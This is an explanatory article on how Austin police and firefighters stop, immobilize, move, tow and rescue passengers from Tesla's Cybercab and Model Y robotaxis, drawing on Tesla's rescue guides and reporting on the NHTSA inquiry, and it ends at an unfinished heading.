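A Cybercab stays in Autonomous Mode while it is parked or idle, so one that isn't moving may just be waiting for a green light. Tesla's Model Y plan lists only four things that switch the mode off: a Tesla representative, a collision or similar event, a police stop, and charging.

Police may also encounter more empty Cybercabs driving around than empty Model Ys. Between rides, a Model Y goes to a charging station or parking lot. A Cybercab may instead drive around its service area until someone books it, according to the plan The Autopian quotes.

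The best outward sign of what the car is doing is its hazard lights. Tesla's rule for the Model Y is to assume that the car is in Autonomous Mode unless these lights are flashing rapidly, at about twice the normal rate. The Cybercab uses the same signals:

| Hazard lights | What the car is probably doing |
|---|---|
| Off | Operating in Autonomous Mode, unless it is charging |
| Normal rate, car parked | Picking up or dropping off a passenger, still in Autonomous Mode |
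| Fast, car parked | Standing with Autonomous Mode off, for example after a police stop or a collision |
| Fast, car moving | Looking for a safe place to stop because of a hardware or connection fault |
| Normal rate, person at the wheel | Running under manual control, which is possible only in the few test cars with a steering wheel |

Fast flashing is therefore reassuring only once the car has parked. An officer who has never seen the two flash rates side by side may find them hard to tell apart. The light bars also pulse at a pick-up, which helps the officer tell the difference.

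### The traffic stop

A Cybercab is easy to recognize, but a Model Y Robotaxi can be distinguished only by its gold lettering and empty driver's seat. After identifying the car, the officer pulls up behind it and turns on both lights and siren. Tesla designed the Cybercab to detect an emergency vehicle following it with lights and siren on and to park at the first safe place, without blocking a private driveway if possible. On a highway, the car first moves to the rightmost lane and may then take some time to find a spot, so a delay doesn't necessarily mean it has failed to detect the officer's vehicle.

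The Model Y steps don't cover a car that keeps driving. An officer could call Robotaxi Support while following it. Anyone on board can also press the Stop button between the ceiling lights to request that the car pull over and to reach Robotaxi Support, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

When the car has parked, the officer stays behind it and waits for the fast flashing. A Robotaxi that has pulled aside to let an ambulance pass doesn't give this signal and may set off again as soon as the road is clear.

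The officer then contacts Robotaxi Support. The direct line for first responders is (512) 276-5391, and Tesla Roadside Assistance, on (877) 798-3752, is the alternative. Tesla asks callers to have these details ready:

- their name, agency and badge number
- the car's license plate or vehicle identification number (VIN)
- the location

The plate is the better choice because an officer can read it from the patrol car. The VIN is on top of the dashboard, so the officer would have to walk up to the windshield to read it.

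Officers can also talk to Tesla through the car. On a Model Y, the front windows roll down during a stop and the officer speaks into the cabin. On a Cybercab, the officer can use the B-pillar speakers without an open window. If the connection hasn't started by itself, someone inside can touch Support on the screen. But an officer has to approach the car to use the speakers, and Tesla recommends contacting its staff before doing that. The officer can do so by phoning from the patrol car.

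An officer who needs help moving a Cybercab must be in uniform and hold a badge or official identification up to the camera on the B-pillar. A Tesla representative checks the identification before giving access to the car's controls. Tesla's rescue guide doesn't mention this check for requests to immobilize the car. That seems sensible, because an impostor could do less harm by keeping a car still than by moving it.

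Before going further, the officer asks the representative to confirm that Autonomous Mode is off. On a Model Y, the officer can also check that the SELF-DRIVING text is gone from the screen, but Tesla warns that the lack of a visual sign doesn't prove the mode is off. A quick-reference sheet attached to the same plan also still gives the older steering-wheel icon as the sign to look for. The Cybercab's rescue guide includes no such screen check, so the representative's answer matters more.

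An officer who wants a Cybercab's registration and proof of insurance has to ask Robotaxi Support. A Model Y Robotaxi carries these papers in its glove box, but the Cybercab has no glove box. The Model Y automatically saves camera recordings from before and after a stop. Tesla releases such recordings, and data from the Cybercab, to police only with a warrant, subpoena or similar legal document.

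There is no public account of an Austin officer pulling over a Cybercab, so it is not known how reliably the car detects a patrol car behind it in heavy traffic or rain.

### Four steps to immobilize the car

A parked car with Autonomous Mode off could still roll, and the representative could be mistaken about its state. Tesla therefore asks responders to immobilize every Cybercab in four steps:

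1. **Ask Tesla to immobilize it.** This comes first because nobody has to go near the car.
2. **Cage it.** The cage goes in front of the car, behind it and on both sides, in view of the cameras. A car that detects an obstacle on every side should stay where it is even if Autonomous Mode is still on.
3. **Chock the wheels.** Chocks don't depend on Tesla, the cameras or the software. They also stop the car from rolling, which a cage can't do.
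4. **Open a door and keep it open.** Tesla designed the Cybercab to park and disengage Autonomous Mode when a door opens and stays open. Unbuckling a passenger's seat belt has the same effect, but that is no help with an empty car.

Caging is the least familiar of these to most crews, and the guide doesn't specify what objects to use, how many, or how far from the car to put them. It gives an email address for more information, but Tesla doesn't monitor it for emergency requests, so crews need to ask before they meet a stalled car. A patrol car parked close behind would presumably block the rear. Gaps could be a problem because Tesla designed the car to follow paths marked by cones, and it might follow a badly placed row out of the cage.

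When nobody at Tesla answers, responders cage the car first because the remaining steps put them within arm's reach of a car that may still drive off. A firefighter has to crouch beside a wheel to chock it, and whoever opens a door has to stand where the car might brush past them. Responders can build most of the cage from farther away, although somebody still has to put an object in front of the car.

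Before opening a door, responders should check the front corners of the car for damage around the door's powered strut. If there is damage, the strut's springs can fly out when the door opens. Tesla advises using the undamaged side or, if that isn't possible, opening the door only partway.

The door then needs a solid prop, because it can close under its own power. It closes when a passenger finishes a trip, or when someone presses the button outside or on the screen. It also closes at the start of a ride once the passenger has buckled up, so a passenger who buckles up again during a stop could undo both ways of disengaging the car at once. Tesla tells riders that a door may not close if it senses something in its path, so a prop may stop the motor as well as hold up the door.

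Tesla's rescue guide then tells responders to wait for a representative to confirm that autonomous activity is off before any "significant interaction" with the car. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet*, a four-page summary, asks for confirmation "whenever possible," which is more realistic for a crew with an injured passenger and no phone signal. If necessary, that crew can disable the car completely by cutting the first responder loop.

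### Example: an empty Cybercab in a traffic lane

Suppose an officer finds an empty Cybercab stopped in the right-hand lane of a busy street, with no sign of a crash. The officer parks behind it and turns on the emergency lights. The Model Y plan doesn't call for a siren here, since the car has already stopped.

In the simplest case, the Cybercab's hazard lights are flashing fast. The officer phones Robotaxi Support from the patrol car and reads out the plate number. The representative immobilizes the Cybercab and confirms that Autonomous Mode is off. The officer then cages the car, chocks it and props a door open. Moving it out of the lane is a separate step, and the officer will have to immobilize it again afterward.

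**If the hazards are flashing normally,** the car is probably waiting for a passenger or has just dropped one off, and it could leave at any moment. The officer should keep out of its path and ask Robotaxi Support what it is doing. If it drives away, the lane is clear and the officer may not need to do anything else. If it stays, the officer should ask Tesla to immobilize it and should not walk up to it based on the lights alone.

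**If the call fails,** the officer tries the other number. If that fails too, the officer cages the car before approaching it to try the B-pillar speakers. The officer then chocks the wheels and opens the door. Fast flashing may mean the car has lost its connection, in which case the speakers may not work either. Even if a call goes through, the representative may not be able to control the car. The officer can ask whether Tesla sees the car's current state or only its last report.

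**If the door closes again,** the officer should assume that the car can drive. Tesla recommends blocking the door because the car may re-engage Autonomous Mode once the door shuts. After a police stop or a collision, by contrast, only Tesla can turn the mode back on under the Model Y plan. The officer steps clear and leaves the cage and chocks in place. If the car stays still, the officer presses the B-pillar button to reopen the door, props it more firmly and asks Tesla to confirm the car's state again. Tesla warns riders not to force a moving door, so the officer should not pull on it. A second press of the button stops the door.

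If the door drops under its own weight, the cause is more likely a damaged strut or a loss of low-voltage power. The button may not reopen it then, and whoever lifts it by hand has to hold it up until the prop is in place.

### How the stop ends

When the work is done, the officer removes the cage, the chocks and whatever was holding the door, and tells Robotaxi Support that the stop is over. The officer can ask for a tow truck or cleaning crew in the same call. Under the Model Y plan, a Tesla representative then reviews the incident and either turns Autonomous Mode back on or moves the car remotely. The police don't return the car to service, and a passenger can't do so by touching the screen.

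Tesla tells responders to remove the equipment before making the call, which is reasonable if its staff have already confirmed that Autonomous Mode is off. An officer who never got through can't be sure of that, and closing the door might let the car leave. In that case it would be safer to leave the cage and chocks in place and the door open until Tesla answers or its staff arrive.

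## How to move a stalled Cybercab without a steering wheel

If an immobilized Cybercab is blocking traffic, responders can ask Tesla to drive it away remotely, steer it themselves from its touchscreen, push it, or call a tow truck. The first three options require low-voltage power and, in practice, help from Robotaxi Support.

### Asking Tesla to drive it away

Under Tesla's April plan for the Model Y, responders start by requesting a remote move. The plan for the Cybercab is less clear. In the passage that SchwarzTech quotes, responders begin by moving the car themselves and ask the Tesla representative for "guidance or assistance." Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs*, which describes Tesla's manual from around the launch, says that Tesla will usually move the car remotely. That is Gizmodo's paraphrase, but the article also quotes wording that isn't in the June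 rescue guide, so it may reflect a newer version. Officers can request a remote move without making an extra call, since using the touchscreen or pushing the car starts with the same phone call.

Tesla could drive its robotaxis remotely before the Cybercab entered service. According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, Tesla told US Senator Ed Markey's office that remote staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or slower, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The staff work in Austin and in Palo Alto, California. Tesla said the purpose was to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or field worker to reach it. At 10 mph, a car crosses a 60-foot intersection in about four seconds, so the time it takes to reach someone at Tesla will usually matter more than the 10 mph limit.

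Moving the car remotely requires a working data connection, so it may be impossible if the car pulled over because it lost its connection. The car also can't be moved remotely after its airbags deploy, because deployment triggers a fuse that disconnects the 400-volt battery from the motor.

If nothing is wrong with the car, the representative may be able to turn Autonomous Mode back on and let it drive off. Either way, the crew first has to remove the chocks, clear a way out of the cage and close the door. It would be sensible to agree with the representative that the car will stay put until everyone has stepped away.

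### Steering from the touchscreen

If Tesla can't move the car, a responder who passes the identity check at the B-pillar camera can use its on-board controls.

The controls are a virtual joystick on the car's screen. Two riders, Matthew Skrzypczak and David Moss, found it by accident in early September and posted videos. Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026) describes a gray box in the bottom left of the screen. Swiping up or down appears to drive the car forward or backward, and swiping left or right appears to turn it. Separate buttons stop the car and sound the horn.

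Neither rider could make the car move, so a responder who sees the joystick can't assume that Tesla has unlocked it. In Skrzypczak's car, the screen still showed fender-camera views of a Tesla charging station. EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026) cites this as a sign that a Tesla employee had last used the controls to reposition the car there. If so, Tesla's staff use the joystick for the same kind of short, slow maneuvers a responder would need to make.

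The joystick needs low-voltage power for the screen and high-voltage power for the motor. It won't work after the airbags deploy or a crew cuts the first responder loop, because either one isolates the high-voltage battery. A crew that wants to drive the car out of the road should do so before cutting the loop, unless someone is in danger.

Tesla's rescue guide doesn't explain how to use the joystick, so crews have to learn it in training or from the representative on the phone. MarketScale's trade article *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin*, which relied on other reporting, says the firefighters' training covered the touchscreen.

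### Pushing it

Tesla's rescue guide allows responders to push a Cybercab a very short distance to make traffic safer, for example when the car stops at an intersection and doesn't accelerate again. There must be little risk of fire or of contact with high-voltage parts, so pushing is a poor choice for a car that is smoking or has torn orange cables.

The car must also be in neutral. The guide describes no way for responders to select neutral themselves and directs them to Robotaxi Support for help. Tesla's staff can remotely shift the Model Y into neutral on request, and they can probably do the same for the Cybercab. Even pushing the car requires it to have power and somebody at Tesla to answer.

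The Cybercab applies its parking brake if it rolls faster than 5 mph, or if its low-voltage power runs low or fails. People pushing on level ground are unlikely to reach 5 mph, a slow jog, but the car could easily exceed that speed on a slope. On a 5 percent grade, a freely rolling car would reach it in roughly 20 feet. The automatic brake is useful in that case because the people pushing have no brake pedal. It would be sensible to avoid pushing the car downhill and to have someone walk alongside with a chock.

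Power failure is more awkward. If the low-voltage supply dies halfway across an intersection, the brake comes on and the car stays there.

The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so someone has to turn the front tires by hand to steer it while it is being moved. Tesla gives this instruction for lining the car up with a winch during towing, and Gizmodo takes it to apply to pushing as well. The safest method is probably to stop the car, turn the tires, step clear and push again, because reaching for a front tire while colleagues are pushing could put a hand or foot under it. Pushing the car straight to the curb is therefore much easier than turning it into a side street.

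The Cybercab guide doesn't define a "very short distance." Tesla's Model Y plan gives limits for winching that car onto a truck or pulling it out of a parking space. The car must be in Tow Mode, which lets it roll freely, and must roll less than 30 feet at under 3 mph. Thirty feet is about the width of three narrow traffic lanes, which would often be enough to clear a road. The Model Y also sounds its horn when Tow Mode is about to cancel. Gizmodo's quotations mention a Tow Mode for the Cybercab, but it is unclear whether the Cybercab gives the same warning.

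### Why the wheels must not spin freely

The Cybercab's motor sits between the front wheels. When the car rolls, the wheels can turn the motor, which then works as a generator. Electric cars use this effect in normal driving to slow down and recharge the battery.

After the car shuts down, its electronics may no longer control the current. Tesla doesn't explain the details, but the current probably heats the motor and the nearby inverter, which converts the battery's direct current to alternating current for the motor. The cooling system may not be running to remove that heat. Tesla warns that the motor can overheat and, in rare cases, the parts around it can catch fire.

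The motor generates more voltage as the wheels turn faster, which would explain why Tesla allows only slow movement over short distances. Neutral presumably lets the car's electronics control the current, and the electronics need low-voltage power to do that.

Cutting the first responder loop isolates the battery, but the wheels still generate electricity when they turn. If the crash has exposed electrical parts, someone pushing the car could get a shock.

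### Calling a tow truck

A tow truck is the slowest option if none is nearby, but it works in the most situations. Tesla recommends a flatbed and requires all four wheels to be off the ground during transport. If the parking brake won't release, the tow crew can put skates under the tires so the car slides onto the truck without its wheels turning. The winch attaches to a strap behind the front license plate.

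Tesla asks tow crews to call Roadside Assistance first and confirm that the car is immobilized. The call is a safety check, and crews don't need Tesla to operate the car. The main obstacles are traffic and space, because a flatbed may have to get through the jam the Cybercab is causing and then needs room in front of the car to load it.

An officer who can't tell whether Tesla will be able to move the car could request a tow truck at the start of the call and cancel it later. Canceling a truck is less trouble than spending ten minutes on the phone before requesting one.

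### What still works after a failure

The table shows which options remain after a single failure. Some entries follow directly from Tesla's guides, and others are inferences from how the car works.

| Failure | Tesla drives it | Responder uses the joystick | Responders push it | Tow truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connection between the car and Tesla | No | No, unless Tesla has already unlocked it | No, unless the car is already in neutral | Yes |
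| No low-voltage power | No | No | No | Yes, with skates or dollies |
| Airbags deployed | No | No | Only if the car can shift to neutral | Yes |
| Touchscreen broken | Probably | No | Yes, if Tesla can select neutral | Yes |
| First responder loop cut | No | No | Only in neutral and with low-voltage power | Yes |

A broken touchscreen is the least serious problem, because Tesla may still be able to drive the car or put it in neutral. The most serious is a loss of low-voltage power, which leaves towing as the only option.

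Crews can sometimes restore a Cybercab's low-voltage power with a jump start, but they need a 48-volt supply. According to the guide, 12-volt and 16-volt supplies won't work, so crews can't jump-start the car from an ordinary patrol car. Tesla advises against restoring this power after a collision because doing so could start an electrical fire.

If a Cybercab loses its data link and stops in an intersection, the officer may still be able to reach Robotaxi Support by phone. But the representative can't send the car commands, see the officer's badge through the B-pillar camera or unlock the joystick. The officer may still have to wait for a tow truck, even though the car has power and an undamaged motor. Asking early in the call whether Tesla can control the car would save time.

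### The firefighters' objection

In the NBC News interview that Wilkins relayed on 11 September, the fire department's Matthew McElearney objected to the touchscreen controls. They are slow, take some practice and need power, and they could fail if the responder has gloves or dirty hands or if the car is damaged. McElearney worried that somebody would try to roll the car slowly with their fingertips and "it zigs when it's supposed to zag."

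McElearney also had concerns about Waymo's and Zoox's cars, and wanted federal regulators to require steering wheels instead of leaving the choice to manufacturers. "We need the feds to step up to the plate on this," McElearney said. McElearney seems to have made this appeal only in the interview, since no formal letter or petition from the fire department has been found.

Tesla does not appear to have replied publicly to McElearney. Its letter to Markey's office suggests it might answer that remote staff can move a stranded car before a firefighter needs to touch it. That would be a good answer when the connection works, but it doesn't help if the car has lost its connection, and Tesla also has to unlock the joystick it provides as an alternative.

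Two months earlier, on 9 July, Jonathan Morrison, who heads the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had taken the opposite view to McElearney's. He told CNBC that for a vehicle designed never to have a human driver, "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls," according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA considers ending steering wheel mandate for robotaxis*. This makes sense for ordinary trips, when a passenger has no need to drive, but McElearney was talking about when the automated system has stopped working and somebody has to move the car.

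A steering wheel and pedals would make the car easier to move on some of those occasions. Firefighters already know how they work, could use them with gloves on, and would have a foot brake. They would help most when the car is undamaged and Tesla has unlocked the controls but can't drive the car remotely.

Manual controls would help much less with a dead car. A responder can't drive a Model Y after its airbags deploy, even though it has a steering wheel. The few test Cybercabs with steering wheels use steer-by-wire, an electronic link between the wheel and the tires, so turning the wheel without power probably wouldn't turn the tires. The Cruise car that the company's own employees couldn't put into manual mode in 2023 also had a steering wheel, and it still needed a tow truck. To solve the whole problem, a federal rule would have to require a way to release the brake, select neutral and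 steer without the car's power or the company's help.

### The federal investigation

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterward. NHTSA opened an investigation called an audit query into the Cybercab on the day of the Austin launch. The opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026), estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles.

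NHTSA is examining the technical data and the process that Tesla used to certify the Cybercab, particularly how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to this kind of car. NHTSA's announcement doesn't mention whether firefighters can move the car.

A company whose car doesn't meet the standards can apply for an exemption, but the law then limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla argues that the Cybercab complies and needs no exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. The limit would soon matter, because Tesla registered more than 1,100 Cybercabs in Texas in the first three months.

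Zoox made a similar argument in 2022 for its own robotaxi, which also has no manual controls. NHTSA investigated, and after about two years Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. It received one in summer 2026 and could then start charging passengers. The Cybercab investigation may likewise not lead to a steering wheel, because even if NHTSA rejects Tesla's reasoning, Tesla could apply for an exemption and keep the design.

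In mid-September, NHTSA issued a Special Order requiring Tesla to justify its certification under oath. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, put the amount at stake at $139 million. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026).

Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions and maintained that the car meets the standards. But *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported on 6 November that the public version of the response contains no information. Outsiders therefore can't judge Tesla's reasoning. As far as is known, the agency has announced no finding since then, and Cybercabs have remained in service.

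EconoTimes reported that Tesla hoped to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Tesla's instructions for moving the car depend on Robotaxi Support being able to identify and control it. It is unclear whether Tesla's staff could do the same for a privately owned Cybercab that isn't part of the Robotaxi service.

### The rules on manual controls

NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. When it announced the audit query, it said it had begun work over the past year on eight sets of rule changes, including ones on brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors. It hoped to finish them "in the coming months" and said the existing standards remain in force until then.

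Transport Topics reported in July that NHTSA had removed the brake-pedal requirement in June for vehicles designed to operate only without a human driver. But NHTSA still listed brake pedals among its unfinished rules in September, so the June step was probably a proposal.

Any change to the steering wheel requirement is at an earlier stage. In the July interview, Morrison said that NHTSA would "absolutely" consider dropping it for driverless cars, but gave no timetable. McElearney is asking for a mandate that NHTSA's head would like to remove. NHTSA could still require some other way for responders to move a driverless car, such as a standard manual release for the brake, but there is no public sign that it plans to.

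## How to free passengers, cut the power and fight a battery fire

When someone is trapped in a Cybercab, getting them out, shutting the car down and cooling a burning battery are more urgent than clearing the road. Tesla's June 2026 rescue guide covers all three tasks. There is no public account of a crew using these instructions at a real crash, so this section uses an invented example.

Suppose a pickup truck runs a red light and hits a Cybercab on its left side, crushing the left door and setting off the airbags. The passenger on the right is shaken but can move. The passenger on the left has both legs trapped under the dashboard.

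### What the car does by itself

Tesla designed the Cybercab to stop, park and turn off Autonomous Mode "where possible" when it detects a collision or an airbag deployment, according to the interaction plan that The Autopian quotes. It then flashes its hazard lights fast, unlocks the doors and opens a voice call between the cabin and Robotaxi Support, whose staff can call 911. Since the airbags deployed in this crash, it should also lower the windows to vent the cabin.

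The voice call partly makes up for not having a driver to question. According to Tesla's rider guide, a cabin camera helps Tesla track whether anyone is on board, and staff may look through it during a call. They may also listen to a short recording from around the time of the crash. The crew can therefore ask Robotaxi Support how many passengers there were, in case one has already left the wreck.

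All of this needs low-voltage power. Tesla warns that the doors may not unlock without enough of it, and the windows and speakers run on the same supply. A dark, silent Cybercab with its windows up has probably lost that power, but the crew should still treat it as a car that could move.

In this crash the airbags have also triggered the battery fuse, so the high-voltage cables should be dead before anyone arrives. Tesla still tells crews to assume they are live, because nobody at the roadside can see whether the fuse worked or what else the impact damaged. In a lighter crash that didn't set off the airbags, the fuse wouldn't have fired.

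### Getting the doors open

The crew first immobilizes the car with the cage and chocks. The left door is crushed, so they go to the right one and check the area around its strut. Tesla also warns passengers to be careful with a door next to a damaged front fender, so the person inside may be hesitating for good reason.

If the strut looks sound, a firefighter presses the button on the B-pillar or asks Robotaxi Support to open the door. If neither works, the firefighter can reach in through the window and use the inside handle. Lifting the handle gently opens the door electrically, and lifting it all the way releases the latch mechanically, without power. The firefighter then pushes the door outward and up and, if the power is out, holds it while a colleague props it.

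There are two complications:

- **The window may break.** If the car has no power and the window is fully up, the glass can crack or shatter when the mechanical release opens the door. Tesla advises passengers to turn their heads away first.
- **The gap may be narrow.** Passengers can't currently open the windows all the way, and it isn't clear whether the same limit applies when the car lowers them after a crash.

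The mechanical release may also fail if the crash has bent the door. On the left side of this car, the crew will have to cut.

### Breaking glass and cutting metal

The door windows are tempered glass, which shatters into small pieces, so a rescuer can break one quickly. The windshield is laminated and holds together. Cutting it produces a lot of glass dust, so Tesla suggests extra breathing protection for passengers and crew. The panel behind each door window is plastic, and a firefighter who mistakes it for a rear side window would lose time, because breaking it doesn't give access to the cabin.

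The outer body panels are also plastic and come away easily, but the frame beneath them is hard to cut. The windshield pillars, B-pillars and door surrounds are ultra-high-strength steel. The door hinges are thick high-strength steel, and Tesla warns that cutting through one may take significant time and effort. A crew that plans to remove the left door at its hinges should allow for the delay and check that its cutter can cut this grade of steel.

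Tesla marks several no-cut zones on a diagram of the car. The main hazards to avoid are:

- gas cylinders that inflate the airbags, near the roof and toward the front
- small explosive charges that tighten the seat belts, at the bottom of the B-pillars
- more charges under the hood near the windshield, which lift the hood if the car hits a pedestrian
- the door struts and their springs
- a tank of compressed air between the rear wheels, with hoses running through the car
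- the main battery and every orange cable

Cutting or crushing a gas cylinder can make it burst and kill someone. The airbag control unit, under the center console, has a reserve that can power it for about ten seconds after everything else is off, so rescuers should not touch it during that time.

Freeing the trapped legs is harder. Rescuers often lift or push a dashboard away from the person under it, using a hydraulic ram braced against the bottom of the car. In a Cybercab, the cabin floor is the top of the battery case, with only a thin layer of high-strength steel over the cells. Tesla forbids pushing down on this floor. The beam behind the dashboard is part steel and part fiber-reinforced plastic, and the plastic can shatter under a heavy load. The guide doesn't suggest another place to brace the ram, so finding one would be a good training exercise on a scrapped car.

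Moving the seat may be enough to free a passenger. The touchscreen controls the seats as long as there is low-voltage power, but they slide forward and back only together. The crew should therefore get the right-hand passenger out first, then move both seats back. Each backrest reclines separately, which may help the crew lift the other passenger out.

Crews may need to steady the car before climbing in. Tesla marks lifting points along the underside and separate points for a Cybercab lying on its side. The battery takes up much of the underside, and a jack or strut pressed against it could break it open.

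### What the first responder loop does

The first responder loop under the hood is on the right-hand side, which Tesla calls the "passenger" side even though both seats are for passengers. Cutting the loop turns off the airbag circuit, which still matters after a crash because a side impact may leave the front airbags unfired. It also removes the low-voltage power that keeps the contactors closed. These large switches connect the main battery to the rest of the car, so opening them isolates the battery.

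After the cut, high voltage should exist only inside the battery pack. It can't be removed from there, because the cells store energy chemically and can't be discharged at once. Tesla compares opening the contactors to turning off a light switch, which leaves electricity in the wires behind it.

Rescuers cut the loop in two places and remove the piece between the cuts. If they cut it only once, the ends could touch again as people move the wreck, which might restore power to the airbags and close the contactors.

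The 48-volt battery can still run the seats, windows and touchscreen after the crew cuts the loop, so they can cut it early and then use the seat controls with less risk of setting off an airbag. To shut down the whole car, they also make a double cut in the 48-volt battery's negative cable, which is black with a yellow stripe. They must not cut the positive cable at the same time, because that can short-circuit the battery.

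Then they wait two minutes, because the low-voltage system takes about one minute to discharge and the high-voltage circuit takes two.

Cutting only the 48-volt cable, as one might disconnect the battery of a gasoline car, may not shut off the power, since the high-voltage system can feed the low-voltage one. It could also disable the controls that keep the car immobilized. Tesla therefore tells responders to cut the loop first, and its four-page rescue sheet recommends cutting the cable "only if necessary."

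Before cutting the cable, the crew should finish whatever needs low-voltage power:

1. Open the working door and prop it.
2. Lower the windows and move the seats.
3. Open the trunk if anyone needs something from it, since Tesla describes only powered ways of opening it.
4. Ask Robotaxi Support for anything its staff can learn or do through the car.
5. Move the conversation to a telephone.

The last step matters because a call through the B-pillar ends when the car loses power, perhaps before Tesla has confirmed that it is immobilized.

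If the car is plugged in, the crew unplugs it before cutting the loop, asking Tesla to unlock the charge port if necessary. If the plug won't come out, they turn off the charging station. If they can't do that either, they can free the plug with a release cable behind the lining of the left rear wheel, but they have to pull the release before the plug to avoid a shock. They should never cut a charging cable that still has power.

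### When the hood won't open

The steps so far require access under the hood, but the Cybercab has no handle or button that crews can use to open it. While the car has low-voltage power, they have to ask Robotaxi Support to open the hood remotely. If that fails, Tesla sends a Rapid Response team, but the guide gives no arrival time, and a trapped passenger may not be able to wait.

If the low-voltage power is dead, the crew can open the hood with their own 48-volt supply. They connect it to the car's jump-start connector and switch it on, which releases the latch immediately. They switch the supply off before unplugging it, because unplugging it live can cause an electric arc. The method has no effect on a car that still has power.

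| State of the car | How to reach a first responder loop |
|---|---|
| Has power, and Tesla can control it | Ask Tesla to open the hood |
| Has power, but Tesla can't be reached or can't control it | Use the second loop, behind the right-hand seat |
| Has no power, and the crew has a 48-volt supply | Open the hood through the jump-start connector |
| Has no power, and the crew has no 48-volt supply | Use the second loop |

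The case in the second row is the hardest, because a car in better electrical condition is harder to shut down. It can happen even when someone at Tesla answers the phone, if the crash has broken the car's data connection.

To reach the second loop from outside, rescuers break the plastic panel at the right B-pillar, then pry off the camera and sensor mount beneath it. The loop is behind two more panels, both made of steel. Tesla admits that this can be difficult and offers a route from inside the cabin, where a rescuer cuts the trim behind the right B-pillar and makes the usual double cut in the loop. The inside route looks better in most crashes because it avoids the steel panels and leaves the camera in place. Tesla may need the camera to check someone's badge if the call reconnects.

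In the invented crash, the crew can reach the loop from inside because the right-hand door opens and the passenger there can get out. If the pickup had hit the right side, the loop would be behind crushed metal and perhaps an injured person. The crew might have to start cutting the car open with the airbags still powered, and reach the loop when they could. The guide has no separate procedure for this. It also gives no method for forcing the hood, which firefighters might consider because the exterior panels are plastic. Explosive charges and high-voltage cables are underneath.

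The second loop also can't shut the car down completely. The crew can use it to isolate the main battery and turn off the airbags, but they can't cut the last cable because the 48-volt battery is under the closed hood. Those two steps should usually be enough to continue the rescue.

Opening the hood this way seems to conflict with Tesla's advice against restoring low-voltage power after a collision. The likely explanation is that powering the latch for a few seconds is less risky than restarting the whole system. But a crew that smells burning would have good reason to leave the power supply on the truck and use the second loop.

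### If the battery catches fire

The crew should suspect the main battery if they see smoke or steam coming from it, or hear popping or hissing. Leaking orange liquid is coolant, which may mean the battery pack has broken. Firefighters can treat a fire elsewhere in the car as an ordinary car fire.

A battery fire needs a great deal of water. Tesla estimates 3,000 to 8,000 gallons, applied directly to the battery, and asks crews to request more water early. City fire engines in the United States commonly carry 500 to 750 gallons. Austin's exact tank size is unconfirmed, but within that range the fire would take:

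| Tank size | Tankloads for 3,000 gallons | Tankloads for 8,000 gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 500 gallons | 6 | 16 |
| 750 gallons | 4 | 11 |

One hose flowing at 150 gallons a minute would empty a 500-gallon tank in under three and a half minutes. The first engine can therefore hold a fire back while people get out, but it needs a hydrant or a supply of tankers to put the fire out. A hydrant is probably nearby downtown, but there may not be one close to a crash on a highway or at the edge of the service area. In that case, the officer in charge would have to ask for tankers almost as soon as smoke appears. Crews can use carbon dioxide or dry chemical extinguishers until water arrives. Tesla doesn't recommend foam.

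Getting water to the battery is also difficult because it is under the floor, and the Cybercab has only 5.7 inches of ground clearance. In its rescue sheet, Tesla asks crews to cool the battery case from below, which may mean lifting or tilting the car if that is safe. They can spray water from a safe distance into a hole the crash has made in the battery, but must not make a hole themselves. Tesla also advises against lowering the car into a container of water.

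The smoke contains hydrogen fluoride and other poisons. Everyone close to the car needs full protective clothing and breathing apparatus, and police may have to move people who are downwind. Heat can also burst the airbag cylinders, so firefighters knock down the flames before going near the cabin. That delay is hard to accept when someone is trapped inside, and it is another reason to have a hose ready before the cutting starts.

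After the flames are out, the crew watches the battery with a thermal camera. Heat takes time to travel from the cells to the case, so they should stop spraying water and wait before trusting a reading. The seat belts may falsely show up as hot spots because Tesla wove infrared material into the webbing.

According to Tesla's guide, a battery may take up to 24 hours to cool, and somebody should monitor its temperature for at least that long. Police or a tow crew may take the car before then, but only after at least 45 minutes with no fire, smoke, popping, hissing or heating, and only if the battery has cooled completely. The guide doesn't make clear who continues the monitoring if the car leaves early, so the fire department and the tow company need to agree on that.

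At 150 gallons a minute, 3,000 gallons takes 20 minutes to apply and 8,000 takes 53. With another 45 quiet minutes afterward, a single Cybercab fire would keep at least one engine busy for 65 to 98 minutes. The actual time would probably be longer, since this calculation leaves out the rescue, any pause to find water and any return of the heat.

### Towing and storing the wreck

The water makes the car heavier and can cause new electrical faults. Before the car leaves, the crew raises its front by about a foot to drain it, which may also make another fire less likely. Anyone lifting a waterlogged Cybercab should stay at least five feet from the battery and wear protection rated for its voltage.

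As with any stalled Cybercab, the tow crew keeps all four wheels off the ground. If no flatbed is available, a wheel-lift truck can raise the front wheels while the rear wheels ride on dollies. Tesla asks for eight tie-down points on the wheels, and the large wheel covers may have to come off if the straps rub against them. Drivers need to unhook the winch before setting off because leaving it attached can damage the car.

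High-voltage parts can remain dangerous to handle even a day after a crash, so the tow crew should treat them as live until a qualified responder confirms that they aren't.

After a fire, or a collision that may have broken the battery, the Cybercab has to be kept outdoors, at least 50 feet from other vehicles, buildings and anything that can burn. The same distance applies to cars recovered from water. A circle with a 50-foot radius covers about 7,850 square feet, or nearly a fifth of an acre. An ordinary city tow yard may not have that much room, so it would help Austin's police to know in advance which yards do.

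### What is new to a crew that knows electric cars

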